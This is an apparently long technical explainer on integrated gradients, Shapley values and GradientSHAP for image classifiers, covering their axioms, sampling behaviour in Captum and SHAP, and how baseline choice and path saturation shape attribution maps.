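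To exclude such cases, Lundstrom and colleagues added an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no attribution may be negative if moving numbers from their baseline values towards their input values never lowers the score. For smooth models, the methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and this axiom are exactly the averages over one-directional paths. The proof adds a steep linear function to the score so that the sum never falls, applies Friedman's theorem to the sum, and uses linearity to subtract the linear function. The result extends to ReLU networks if the paths don't run along kinks. Lundstrom and colleagues left open whether the original axioms, without non-decreasing positivity, allow methods other than averages over paths.

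The second step in the 2017 argument was that, among path methods, only the straight line satisfies symmetry. If one number gets ahead of another along a path, one can build a function that treats the two interchangeably but for which the path gives more credit to the one behind, as with x1·x2 above. This works when the two numbers have equal values in the input and in the baseline. Lerma and Lucas pointed out that the symmetry axiom imposes no condition when the values differ, so a method can use a straight path in the first case and a curved one in the second and still satisfy the axiom.

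Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a simple example of such a path:

γ_i(t) = x′_i + (x_i − x′_i) · t^((x_i − x′_i)²).

Integrated gradients follows a straight path from the baseline to the input, but other paths also satisfy the symmetry axiom. On one such path, two equally bright pixels fade in together from black, but a dim pixel starts faster than a bright one. For f = x1·x2 at the input (1, 0.5), with baseline (0, 0), this path gives attributions of 0.4 to x1 and 0.1 to x2, while integrated gradients gives 0.25 to each.

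This disproves the claim of uniqueness, but it isn't a reason to use the curved path. Lerma and Lucas call their counterexample artificial and would keep straight lines unless there were a justification for abandoning them.

Some researchers propose other paths for practical reasons. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) uses the network's gradients to choose the path, and includes a proof that interchangeable pixels with equal values move together. This proof covers the symmetry axiom as stated above, although Sarpong and Commey describe the method as losing symmetry. The method can lose linearity, because the path for the sum of two models may differ from the path for either model alone.

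### The repaired theorems

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn rebuilt the uniqueness claim with additional axioms. They proved four results, each of which singles out integrated gradients.

| Methods considered | Axioms |
|---|---|
| Single paths on which each number moves in one direction | Symmetry, affine scale invariance |
| All methods that use a baseline | Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality |
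| All methods that use a baseline | Completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity (plus non-decreasing positivity for ReLU networks) |
| All methods that use a baseline, on smooth models only | A fixed rule for products of powers, continuity |

Affine scale invariance means that a change of units doesn't change the attributions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's example is temperature, which should get the same credit in Fahrenheit as in Celsius. For images, it shouldn't matter whether pixel values run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255. The curved path above violates this axiom because the exponent depends on the units. The axiom requires the path to keep the same shape for every input and baseline. Symmetry makes it straight between an input of all ones and a baseline of all zeros, so it must be straight everywhere. Of the four results, this result is perhaps the easiest to accept for images,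 but it applies only to methods that use a single path.

Proportionality requires that when a model's score depends only on the sum of its inputs and the baseline is zero, each input's attribution is proportional to its value. This is natural when the inputs are amounts of money that people invested together, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it seems less so for machine learning. In such a model, a pixel twice as bright as another would get twice the credit.

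Symmetric monotonicity requires that if one model always responds to an input feature at least as strongly as another model responds to some feature, the first feature's attribution per unit of change must be at least as large as the second's.

The last result requires a method to divide the credit for a product such as x1²·x2 in proportion to the powers, here 2/3 to x1 and 1/3 to x2. It extends this rule to smooth functions by approximating them with polynomials. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find the rule equitable, at least when one power is 100 and the other is 1. But an equal split is also defensible, because the product is zero if either factor is zero.

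None of these results shows that integrated gradients is the best method for every purpose. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think a single best method is unlikely to exist, since no cost-sharing rule can have every desirable property. They suggest using the less common axioms to judge when integrated gradients is suitable. For example, someone who rejects proportionality can't rely on the second result.

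### What the axioms leave open

The theorems assume that a baseline has already been chosen. If the baseline in the toy example is a half-faded copy of the photograph, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the eyes' combined presence is already 1 at the start of the path. Their gradient is therefore zero all along it, and the attributions are (0, 0, 0.1). These add up to the difference in score, 1.2 − 1.1, and satisfy all the axioms, but the attribution map no longer highlights the cat.

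The six axioms also don't require similar images to have similar maps. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients for max(x1, x2) is (1, 0) at the input (1, 0.99) and (0, 1) at the input (0.99, 1). The images are nearly identical and their scores are equal, but all the credit moves from one pixel to the other. Lundstrom and colleagues proved that the attributions can't jump like this if the model's gradient changes gradually. ReLU and max functions don't meet this condition.

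Satisfying the axioms also doesn't ensure that a map is useful to the person reading it. Sundararajan and colleagues applied their method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. In their example, the insides of the lesions got negative attributions and the edges got positive ones, which they took to mean that the network focuses on the boundaries. Completeness guarantees that the exact attributions add up to the change in the network's score, but a specialist could still misread the map or diagnose no more accurately with it.

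## What does GradientSHAP take from Shapley values?

GradientSHAP averages integrated gradients over several baselines, estimating the average from randomly sampled gradients. The "SHAP" in its name refers to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among the players who earned it together. For an image classifier, the payoff is the class score and the players are pixels or regions. GradientSHAP borrows from this theory, but it doesn't generally compute Shapley values, even with unlimited sampling.

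### Averaging over every order

Suppose that the players join a game one at a time. Each new player changes the payoff by some amount, called its marginal contribution, which may depend on who joined earlier. A player's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the players can join. If v(S) is the payoff when only the group S has joined, the value of player i is

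φ_i = Σ (|S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!) · (v(S with i) − v(S)).

n is the number of players, |S| is the number in S, and the sum runs over every group S that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The members of S can arrive in |S|! orders and the players after i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders, so the fraction is the product of these two counts divided by n!, the total number of orders.

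In the three-region classifier, f = min(1, x1 + x2) + 0.2·x3, let v(S) be the score when only the regions in S are visible. Whichever eye is added first raises the score by 1, and the other adds nothing. Each eye comes before the other in three of the six orders in which the regions can be added, so its average contribution is 0.5. The background always adds 0.2. The Shapley values are therefore (0.5, 0.5, 0.2), the same as the integrated gradients. Occlusion gave each eye 0 because it measures only what a region adds when it is added last.

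Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that his rule is the only one with all four of the properties that *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) lists. The values add up to the total payoff. A player who never changes the payoff gets 0. Two players whose contributions are always equal get equal values. When two games are added together, each player's values are added too. These properties resemble the axioms for integrated gradients, but they describe a game in which each player is either in or out, whereas a pixel can be half faded.

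### Too many groups of pixels

An exact calculation needs the payoff for every group, and n players can form 2ⁿ groups. Hama and colleagues note that a method that must work on any model can't avoid this exponential growth in computation. With a 4 × 4 grid of patches, the classifier must score 65,536 images, which is feasible. With 60 superpixels, it must score about 1.15 × 10¹⁸, which would take about 37 million years at 1,000 images per second. If each of the 150,528 numbers in a 224 × 224 colour image is a player, the number of groups has more than 45,000 digits.

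Sampling the orders reduces the computation, as Mei and Lin (2026) describe for bank forecasts in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*. The analyst draws some random orders, adds the players one at a time in each, and averages each player's contributions. The contributions in each order add up to the total change in payoff, so the averages do too, even with a small sample, although the individual shares may be inaccurate. With 60 superpixels, each order takes 59 runs of the network besides those on the full and empty images. With separate pixel values, it takes 150,527, many times more than the 8,000 masked images in a RISE map.

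Since one backward pass covers every pixel value, a gradient-based substitute is attractive, even if it changes the quantity slightly.

### What SHAP adds

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed Shapley values as a common standard for attribution methods. They named the approach SHAP, for "Shapley additive explanations". They observed that LIME, DeepLIFT and several other methods all explain a prediction with a sum:

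g(z′) = φ_0 + Σ φ_i · z′_i,

where z′_i is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. They then set out three properties that such a sum should have:

- Local accuracy: with every feature present, the sum equals the model's score. LIME's equal-weight surrogate for the toy classifier fails this, since it gives 1.45 for a photograph that scores 1.2.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input being explained gets 0.
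- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature's marginal contribution rises or stays the same for every group of other features, its attribution doesn't fall.

Lundberg and Lee concluded that only Shapley values have all three properties. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found a counterexample. Suppose the score is 1 when three regions are all present and 0 otherwise. A method that always adds the regions in the same order gives all the credit to the last one, yet it still has the three properties. The Shapley value gives each region 1/3. Requiring symmetry as well rules out the fixed-order method.

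There is also a problem that no uniqueness theorem solves. The theorem starts from a game whose payoffs are known, but a network has no built-in score for a photograph with some pixels missing. Sundararajan and Najmi show that researchers have filled this gap in several ways and obtained different "Shapley values" for the same prediction. One version, which they call baseline Shapley, takes the missing values from a single baseline, as in the toy example. Lundberg and Lee instead use a conditional expectation:

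v(S) = E[f(z) | z matches the photograph on S].

This is the average score over all images that agree with the photograph on the features in S. It is hard to estimate because the training set may contain no other image that matches even a few of the photograph's pixels exactly. Lundberg and Lee therefore allow two simplifications. If we assume the features are independent, we can fill in the hidden ones with values from other images, regardless of what is visible. If we also assume the model is linear, we can set the hidden features to their averages and run the model only once.

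Assuming independence can change the attributions even in a simple model. Suppose two pixels are always equal, with both 0 in half of the images and 1 in the other half. The model outputs the value of the first pixel, and both pixels are 1 in the photograph. Under the conditional definition, learning either pixel raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, so each pixel gets 0.25. Under independence, the first gets 0.5 and the second gets 0.

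Sundararajan and Najmi find it counterintuitive to credit a feature that the model ignores. In their test on diabetes data, a linear model used only three of ten features, but the conditional version gave non-zero attributions to the other seven. Hama and colleagues see a use for such credit in fairness audits, where a lender's model might discriminate through a proxy for a variable it doesn't contain. The version that assumes features are independent seems better suited to showing which pixels a classifier used.

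### Kernel SHAP

Lundberg and Lee also showed that LIME produces Shapley values if its masks have the right weights. Their method, Kernel SHAP, fits LIME's linear surrogate with no penalty for complexity. A mask that shows s of the n regions has weight

(n − 1) / (C(n, s) · s · (n − s)),

where C(n, s) is the number of different masks that show s regions. The weight is infinite when s is 0 or n, which forces the surrogate to match the classifier exactly on the empty image and on the full photograph.

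In the three-region example, the other six masks all have weight 1/3, and the fit is g = 0.5·z1 + 0.5·z2 + 0.2·z3. LIME with equal weights had the same three coefficients plus an intercept of 0.25, which is why it overshot. The coefficients can also differ between the two methods. When the score is the product of the three presences, LIME gives each region 1/4, while Kernel SHAP gives each 1/3, so that the three coefficients add up to the full image's score of 1.

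LIME's kernel gives more weight to masks that hide little of the image, whereas the Shapley kernel is symmetric, so a mask that shows only one superpixel gets the same weight as one that hides only one. With 60 superpixels, the masks that show only one have about 15 times as much total weight as the masks that show 30, even though vastly more masks show 30. LIME's default sampling almost never draws a mask that shows or hides only a few superpixels.

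Lundberg and Lee found that Kernel SHAP needed fewer runs of the model than sampling feature orders to reach similar accuracy. Kernel SHAP gives exact Shapley values only if it uses every mask, so it can only approximate them for 60 superpixels, which have 2^60 possible masks.

### From one baseline to many

GradientSHAP comes from a different line of work, which starts from integrated gradients. Most of the method appears in Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors and expected gradients*, whose authors include Lundberg and Lee. The aim was to avoid relying on a single baseline. Erion and colleagues draw baselines x′ from a distribution, such as the training images, and average the integrated gradients over them:

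EG_i(x) = E[IG_i(x, x′)].

Here IG_i(x, x′) is the integrated gradients attribution of number i from baseline x′, and the expectation is over baselines. The integral over α inside it is also an average, namely the expected value when α is a random number drawn uniformly from that range. The two averages can therefore become one:

EG_i(x) = E[(x_i − x′_i) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i],

where the expectation is now over both x′ and α. Erion and colleagues call this expected gradients.

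The second, combined form is easier to estimate. Integrated gradients from 100 baselines, with 50 steps each, would take 5,000 gradients. With the combined form, each random draw of a baseline and a point needs one gradient, and the user can choose the number of draws, such as 200.

For each baseline, integrated gradients add up to f(x) − f(x′), so their average adds up to f(x) minus the average score of the baselines. If the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.90 on the photograph and an average of 0.01 on the baselines, the attributions add up to 0.89. Averaging also preserves linearity and implementation invariance. Symmetry holds only if interchangeable pixels have the same distribution of values in the baselines. If one of two such pixels tends to be darker in the baselines, they can get different attributions even when they are equally bright in the photograph.

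Erion and colleagues designed the method to train networks as well as explain them. For example, they penalized an image classifier when neighbouring pixels had very different attributions. Training this way requires new attributions at every step, and earlier work had found that using integrated gradients could make training up to 30 times slower. They needed only one draw per step because the random errors average out over many steps, which doesn't help someone looking at a single map.

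They also compared expected gradients with integrated gradients on 18 measures of whether an attribution method finds the most important features. Expected gradients did better on 17, but usually by a small margin, such as 3.73 against 3.67. The data were synthetic and the measures overlap, so this is weak evidence about photographs.

### The algorithm

GradientSHAP estimates expected gradients by random sampling and can also add noise to the photograph. It repeats these steps:

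1. Draw a baseline b at random from the chosen set.
2. If smoothing is on, add random noise to the photograph x. Call the result x̃, which is simply x if smoothing is off.
3. Draw a number α uniformly between 0 and 1, and form the image b + α(x̃ − b).
4. Compute the gradient of the class score at that image.
5. Multiply each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of x̃ − b.

The attribution map is the average of the results of step 5.

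Two widely used implementations are Captum's GradientShap and the GradientExplainer in SHAP, the software library named after the method.

| | Captum's GradientShap | SHAP's GradientExplainer |
|---|---|---|
| Draws by default | 5 | 200 |
| Noise by default | None | None |
| Baselines | Supplied by the user, preferably more than one | Supplied by the user as a "background dataset" |

With five draws, a map can use at most five baselines, however many the user supplies. The example in Captum's documentation supplies 20 baselines of random noise and keeps the default of five draws, so each map leaves at least 15 of them unused. SHAP's *Explain an Intermediate Layer of VGG16 on ImageNet (PyTorch)* uses ImageNet photographs as baselines and 200 draws. It attributes the prediction to an inner layer of the network instead of the pixels, on the grounds that explaining a prediction in terms of the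 original image is harder. SHAP's software can also return the variances of its estimates, which help users judge whether 200 draws are enough.

The noise option comes from SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image. Captum adds the noise with a wrapper called *NoiseTunnel*, which can also smooth other attribution methods. The wrapper passes on the noisy copy instead of the photograph, so the noise affects both the difference in step 5 and the point where the gradient is taken.

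With noise, Captum's attributions explain the average score of the noisy copies minus the average score of the baselines, and no longer the score of the photograph itself. For example, suppose an image has a single pixel x, its score is x², and the pixel is 0 in both the photograph and the baseline. Without noise, the difference between them is 0, so the attribution is 0. With noise of standard deviation σ, Captum's estimate converges to σ², the average score of the noisy copies. SHAP's documentation describes its smoothing option only as adding noise to the input, so users have to check the code to see how the noise enters the difference between input and baseline.

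### The smaller of two numbers

Integrated gradients, GradientSHAP and the Shapley value can give different attributions even for a model with only two inputs. Let f(x1, x2) = min(x1, x2), with the input (1, 3), so that the output is 1.

x1 is the smaller number all along the straight path from the baseline (0, 0), so the gradient is always (1, 0) and integrated gradients gives x1 all the credit. For the Shapley value, each input switches from its baseline value to its final value in one step. The score stays at 0 after the first switch and rises to 1 after the second, whichever input switches first, so each input gets 0.5.

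From the baseline (3, 0), x1 falls from 3 to 1 while x2 rises from 0 to 3. At a fraction α of the way, the image is (3 − 2α, 3α). The gradient is (0, 1) until α reaches 0.6, because x2 is smaller, and (1, 0) after that. Integrated gradients therefore gives x1 an attribution of −2 × 0.4 = −0.8 and x2 an attribution of 3 × 0.6 = 1.8.

The Shapley value is again the average over the two orders. If x1 switches first, the score stays at 0 and then rises to 1, so x1 contributes 0 and x2 contributes 1. If x2 switches first, the score rises to 3 and then falls to 1, so x2 contributes 3 and x1 contributes −2. The averages are −1 for x1 and 2 for x2.

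| Baseline | Integrated gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (3, 0) | (−0.8, 1.8) | (−1, 2) |
| Average of the two | (0.1, 0.9) | (−0.25, 1.25) |

If GradientSHAP draws the two baselines equally often, it converges to (0.1, 0.9). In both averages, the attributions add up to 1, which is the input's score minus the baselines' average score of 0. But x1's attribution is positive in one average and negative in the other.

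A single draw can be far from the limit. Suppose GradientSHAP draws the baseline (3, 0) and α = 0.3. The image is then (2.4, 0.9), where the gradient is (0, 1). Multiplying this gradient elementwise by the difference between the input and the baseline, (−2, 3), gives the attributions (0, 3). They sum to 3 instead of 1 because completeness holds only for the average over the path.

In this example, half of all draws give (1, 0), 30% give (0, 3) and 20% give (−2, 0). With Captum's default of five draws, about 19% of runs would rank x1 above x2, the reverse of the order reached with unlimited draws, and about 17% would give x2 an attribution of exactly 0. With 200 draws, the standard error of x2's attribution is about 0.1, and the ranking is almost always right. A real network's attributions may vary more or less between draws than these do, so it is worth repeating the calculation with a different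 seed or more draws.

One way to reduce the randomness is to compute gradients at evenly spaced points along the whole path from each sampled baseline to the input. *X-CAL* (Sanchis-Agudo, Cremades and colleagues, 2026) describes this version for a network that compresses images of fluid flow. Using the whole path removes the random choice of α but needs several gradients per baseline.

### Along the edges or through the middle

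More sampling doesn't remove the difference between (0.1, 0.9) and (−0.25, 1.25), because the two methods evaluate the model on different images. The Shapley value switches each input from its baseline value to its photograph value in a single step. If the possible images form a cube, with the baseline at one corner and the photograph at the opposite one, the Shapley paths run along the edges, while integrated gradients follows the diagonal.

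Sundararajan and Najmi connect integrated gradients to Shapley values by cutting each input's change into m equal pieces and treating every piece as a separate player. With m = 1, this is the ordinary Shapley value, which gives (0.5, 0.5) for the min example with baseline (0, 0). With m = 2, each input moves in two half-steps, and averaging over all the orders gives (0.67, 0.33). As m grows, the two inputs advance almost together in nearly all orders, close to the diagonal, and the attributions approach (1, 0). So integrated gradients, or Aumann–Shapley cost sharing, is a kind of Shapley value for a game with infinitely many tiny players.

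Giving x1 all the credit makes sense because it limits the score, but an equal split also makes sense because the score stays at 0 unless both inputs change. Sometimes the two methods disagree only slightly. For the cube of x1 + x2 at the input (5, 1) with baseline (0, 0), Sundararajan and Najmi report 180 and 36 for integrated gradients, and 170 and 46 for the Shapley value.

Computing Shapley values for a photograph requires images in which some pixels come from the photograph and the rest from the baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi expect these mixtures to be less realistic than the faded copies along a path from black, and Hama and colleagues warn that the model's output on an impossible combination may be meaningless. GradientSHAP avoids these mixtures by taking gradients along the diagonal between the baseline and the photograph, but if its baselines are other photographs, the images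 along the diagonal look like double exposures.

### What the name promises

Writers often treat GradientSHAP's results as SHAP values. Sanchis-Agudo and colleagues do so throughout, after describing expected gradients as a way to estimate SHAP values. The documentation for *Gradient Shap* in another library, Interpreto, describes the method as a Shapley value estimator with "strong consistency guarantees" and cites Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper. SHAP's own documentation is worded more carefully. It describes integrated gradients as somewhat different from SHAP values and expected gradients as an adaptation that approximates SHAP values.

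GradientSHAP doesn't guarantee consistency in Lundberg and Lee's sense. For example, again at the input (1, 3) and with (0, 0) as the only baseline, the models min(x1, x2) and x1·x2/3 both output 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. Each feature therefore has the same marginal contributions in both models, so consistency requires the same attributions. The Shapley value gives (0.5, 0.5) for both models, but GradientSHAP converges to (1, 0) for the first and (0.5, 0.5) for the second, because it also depends on the gradients between the baseline and the input.

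*Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) shows that integrated gradients equals baseline Shapley when the score is additive, meaning a sum of separate smooth functions of each input, and also when it contains products of different inputs, such as x1·x2·x3. This holds for every baseline, so it also holds for GradientSHAP's average. Hama and colleagues extend the result to some other interactions, which they call "still quite special". Even a product as simple as x1·x2² makes the two methods disagree. From a zero baseline, the Shapley value divides the credit equally between the two inputs, while integrated gradients divides it in proportion to their powers.

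Feng and colleagues also measured the gap on small ReLU networks trained on simulated data with five or eight inputs, and judged the differences "not excessively big". Nobody can run the same check on an ordinary photograph, because computing exact Shapley values for so many pixels is infeasible.

Even when GradientSHAP matches baseline Shapley values, it can differ from SHAP as Lundberg and Lee defined it, because their definition uses conditional expectations. The two differ even for the simple model in the earlier example with two identical pixels, where GradientSHAP gives (0.5, 0) and the conditional definition gives (0.25, 0.25). They agree for additive models when the features are independent and the baselines come from the same distribution as the data.

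According to Captum's documentation, GradientSHAP assumes that the input features are independent and that the explanation model is linear. Linearity of the explanation model only means that the attributions add up, which is true of any additive method. For the sum to be correct, the classifier itself must also be additive, or close enough to it, which is a harder condition to meet.

Neither condition is realistic for pixels. Neighbouring pixels in a clear sky nearly always have similar colours. Assuming independence ignores this, so a patch of grass from another photograph can replace a piece of the sky. If the classifier were linear, its gradient would be the same at every image, and multiplying that gradient by the difference between the photograph and the average baseline would give the same attributions as GradientSHAP with unlimited draws. There would also be no saturation and no reason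 to sample points along a path.

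## Why can integrated gradients and GradientSHAP miss an object or highlight noise?

Integrated gradients calculates each pixel's attribution by multiplying the difference between the photograph and the baseline by the average gradient along the path between them. A pixel that is the same in both images therefore gets an attribution of zero, however much the classifier depends on it. The map can also show noise in the background when gradients there are large for reasons unrelated to the object.

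### The black parts of a killer whale

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, computed integrated gradients for Inception V4, an ImageNet image classifier. With a black baseline, the map of a killer whale left out the black parts of the animal. Those pixels have the same value in the photograph and the baseline, so x_i − x′_i is 0 and so is their attribution. A white baseline would leave out the white patches instead, and any other single-colour baseline would leave out pixels of its own colour.

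The problem also affects other kinds of data. Sturmfels and colleagues imagine a patient with a blood sugar level of 0, which would be fatal. With a baseline of all zeros, blood sugar receives no attribution for the model's prediction of high risk.

Completeness does not prevent these errors, as a two-pixel image shows. Suppose a classifier recognizes killer whales by a dark pixel next to a bright one. Its score is f = (1 − x1)·x2, where x1 and x2 are the pixel values, with 0 for black and 1 for white. The photograph (0, 1) scores 1.

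| Baseline | Baseline's score | Dark pixel | Bright pixel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| White, (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mid-grey, (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.75 |

The attributions in each row add up correctly, but each row measures the change from a different baseline. Only the bright pixel has to change to turn a black image into the whale image, while only the dark pixel has to change if the starting image is white. The black baseline is meant to represent absence, but black is also the whale's colour, so the method treats the whale as absent and gives it no credit. A grey baseline works well for this image but would fail on a grey elephant.

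### Four alternatives to a single colour

Sturmfels and colleagues compared four other baselines, each of which avoids a fixed blind colour at some cost.

| Baseline | How to make it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum distance | Move every pixel value to the far end of its range | Contains a lot of information about the photograph, so it doesn't represent absence |
| Blurred | Blur the photograph | Gives less credit to pixels that resemble their neighbours |
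| Uniform | Draw every pixel value at random | Some pixels match by chance |
| Gaussian | Add random noise to the photograph | Some pixels match by chance |

When baseline values are drawn uniformly at random, about a tenth of the values in a mid-toned photograph will by chance differ from their baseline values by less than 5% of the full range, so a single map has gaps scattered throughout.

To compare the baselines, they took 1,000 correctly classified photographs, replaced the top-ranked pixels with a mean value or with blur, and recorded how fast the correct class's logit fell. Uniform noise and baselines drawn from the training images did better than most. The blurred baseline did equally well when the pixels were replaced with blur, which suggests that the test favours baselines that resemble the replacement. In a second test, they covered a box around each map's centre of mass. All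 the baselines performed about equally, and only slightly better than a map of random noise, perhaps because objects in ImageNet photographs tend to be in the middle.

These tests can't show which method is best. Every method got 500 samples, although constant baselines need fewer. The strengths of the blur and the Gaussian noise were somewhat arbitrary, and deleting pixels creates out-of-distribution images. Judging the maps by eye is also unreliable. In one example, a network classifies handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy, in images where the brightness of the top left corner indicates the correct label. An edge detector, which ignores the network, draws a convincing outline of the digit. Averaging over training images as baselines highlights the corner, and removing the corner confirms that the network relies on it.

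The best baseline also changes with the kind of image. *Guided Integrated Gradients* scores how well integrated gradients ranks pixels inside human annotations above those outside, where 0.5 is chance. For an Inception network on ImageNet, the score was 0.655 with a black baseline, 0.667 averaged over black and white baselines, and 0.689 averaged over two random images as baselines. For a network that grades photographs of the retina, the order reversed, with 0.833 for black, 0.824 for black and white, and 0.791 for the random images.

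### What GradientSHAP gains and loses

GradientSHAP draws a new baseline for each gradient, so a pixel is certain to get zero only if it matches every baseline drawn. In the two-pixel example, if half of the baselines are black and half are white, each draw gives either (0, 1) or (1, 0), and the average converges to (0.5, 0.5). With Captum's default of five draws, the two attributions cannot be equal, and in about 6% of runs all five baselines have the same colour and one half of the whale is again missing from the attribution.

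The fix also requires baselines that differ from each other. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) describes GradientSHAP as sampling between one baseline and a noisy copy of the input. If that baseline is black, a black pixel differs from it only by the noise, which averages out unless the gradient changes with the noise.

Halving the sampling noise takes about four times as many draws, as with LIME's masks. Evenly spaced steps converge faster, according to Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026) in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, with twice as many steps halving the error for smooth models.

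There is little evidence on how many draws a photograph needs. Erion and colleagues found that attributions had settled by 100 to 200 baselines, but they used synthetic data with 60 features, and a photograph has 150,528. Sturmfels and colleagues observed on photographs that, for the same number of samples, the total converges more slowly than with integrated gradients. They left a comparison across numbers of draws to future work.

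It isn't clear that averaging over baselines produces better maps. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* reports that 50% of the positive attribution from expected gradients fell on the object in ImageNet photographs, compared with 52% for integrated gradients with a single baseline. The difference was within the margin of error.

The choice of baseline images also determines what the map explains, even when a developer simply uses whatever images are at hand. Mei and Lin point out that with a broad set of references, the attributions explain the difference from an expected reference rather than from a particular one. If a photograph has a cat probability of 0.9 and the baselines are other cats that average 0.8, the attributions sum to only 0.1, and the map explains why the model scores this cat slightly higher than the average baseline cat. With landscapes as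 baselines, it would explain nearly the whole score.

### A healthy copy as the baseline

Some diseases appear in an image as the absence of a normal feature. Manometry, for example, records pressure in the oesophagus as an image, and low intensities can mean that the normal wave of contractions is absent. A black baseline then resembles the disease. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, propose that a medical baseline should contain no evidence of the disease, look like a real scan and stay close to the patient's own scan. They generate a healthy version of the patient's scan, called a counterfactual, and use it as the baseline for ordinary integrated gradients.

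They tested two generators on three kinds of image and measured the share of the attribution that fell outside the annotated diseased region, where a lower share is better.

| Baseline or method | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Blurred | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Uniform noise | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| 50 random training images | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
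| Healthy copy from a diffusion model | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Healthy copy from an autoencoder | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Scan minus the diffusion model's healthy copy, no gradients | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

The healthy copies did best overall, though most of the attribution still fell outside the region. Part of the gain comes from the generator, since pixels it doesn't change automatically get zero attribution. The classifier's gradients also contribute, since the plain difference between the two images (last row) does much worse.

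An attribution map can match a doctor's outline and still misrepresent what the classifier uses. Suppose a network detects disease partly from a hospital's label in the corner of the X-ray. If the baseline is a healthy copy of the X-ray that keeps the label, the label gets an attribution of 0, for the same reason that a black whale does with a black baseline. Geiger and colleagues found a related problem when they erased everything outside the annotated region from the black-baseline map. The resulting map did not do well in deletion tests on any dataset, either because the classifier uses information from outside the region or because the altered pixels disrupted its predictions.

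So using the counterfactual means choosing a generator and what counts as healthy, instead of a colour. This choice is better because a doctor can look at the copy and object to it, but the counterfactual also requires more computation.

Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, define neutrality by the classifier's output instead. For a model with two classes, their ideal baseline has a probability of exactly 0.5, lies among the training data and is as close to the input as possible. A path from a more distant point may cross the boundary between the classes several times and mix the gradients from each crossing. At the nearest boundary point, the gradient points straight towards the input, so multiplying it entry by entry by the difference between the input and the baseline gives no negative numbers there.

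The search starts from an example and steps towards a random training example of the class with the lower predicted probability. It takes larger steps when the probability is further from 0.5, and repeats until it reaches the decision boundary at 0.5. Running many searches produces a pool of candidate baselines, and the user picks the nearest. The method found the boundary in four synthetic datasets, including one of 2,500 simulated brain images in which 53 of 5,290 features mattered, and the chosen baselines gave only positive attributions.

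Positive attributions are easier to read, but a classifier can also have real evidence against its answer. The search averages images, so for photographs the baseline would be a blend of several pictures. If the model's prediction is 0.5 for the baseline and 0.9 for the image, the attributions explain only the 0.4 difference. The user no longer has to pick a baseline colour, but the attributions now explain what moved the prediction away from the decision boundary. With 1,000 classes, there are many such boundaries to choose from.

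Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value*, build a set of baselines by keeping random patches of the photograph and replacing the rest with default values. This imitates the groups in a Shapley calculation, but someone still has to choose the default values.

### Speckle from the far end of the path

Even with a good baseline, the map can be noisy. The straight path passes through faded copies of the photograph, and networks often recognize the object long before it has fully appeared. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) measured how far along the path the logit had completed 90% of its rise, averaged over 2,500 ImageNet photographs. It then compared the total absolute attribution from the part of the path after that point with the total from the part before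 it.

| Network | Point where 90% of the rise is complete | Size of later attributions relative to earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.8 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.8 |

By completeness, the attributions from the later, saturated part of the path add up to only 10% of the change in score. The individual values are still large, but the positive and negative ones nearly cancel. For Inception-v3, the finished map had a cosine similarity of 0.88 with the map from the later part and 0.63 with the map from the earlier part, where 1 means the same pattern. Most of the finished map comes from the saturated part of the path, even though integrated gradients was meant to avoid the problem of saturation.

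*Guided Integrated Gradients* gives a geometric reason. The gradient is often more than ten times as large as its component along the path, so nearly all of it points sideways. A linear classifier with three pixels shows the effect:

f = x1 + 5·(x2 − x3).

On the path from a black baseline to the photograph (1, 1, 1), pixels 2 and 3 brighten together, so their term stays at 0 and the score rises only because of pixel 1. The attributions are still (1, 5, −5). The paper found that in real networks, the sideways gradients at different steps tend to be correlated, so they don't reliably cancel.

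Some speckle correctly shows which pixels the classifier depends on. In this classifier, changing pixel 2 or pixel 3 alone moves the score five times as much as changing pixel 1. Its gradient is the same everywhere, so every path gives the same map. Changing the path can remove only speckle caused by variation in the gradient.

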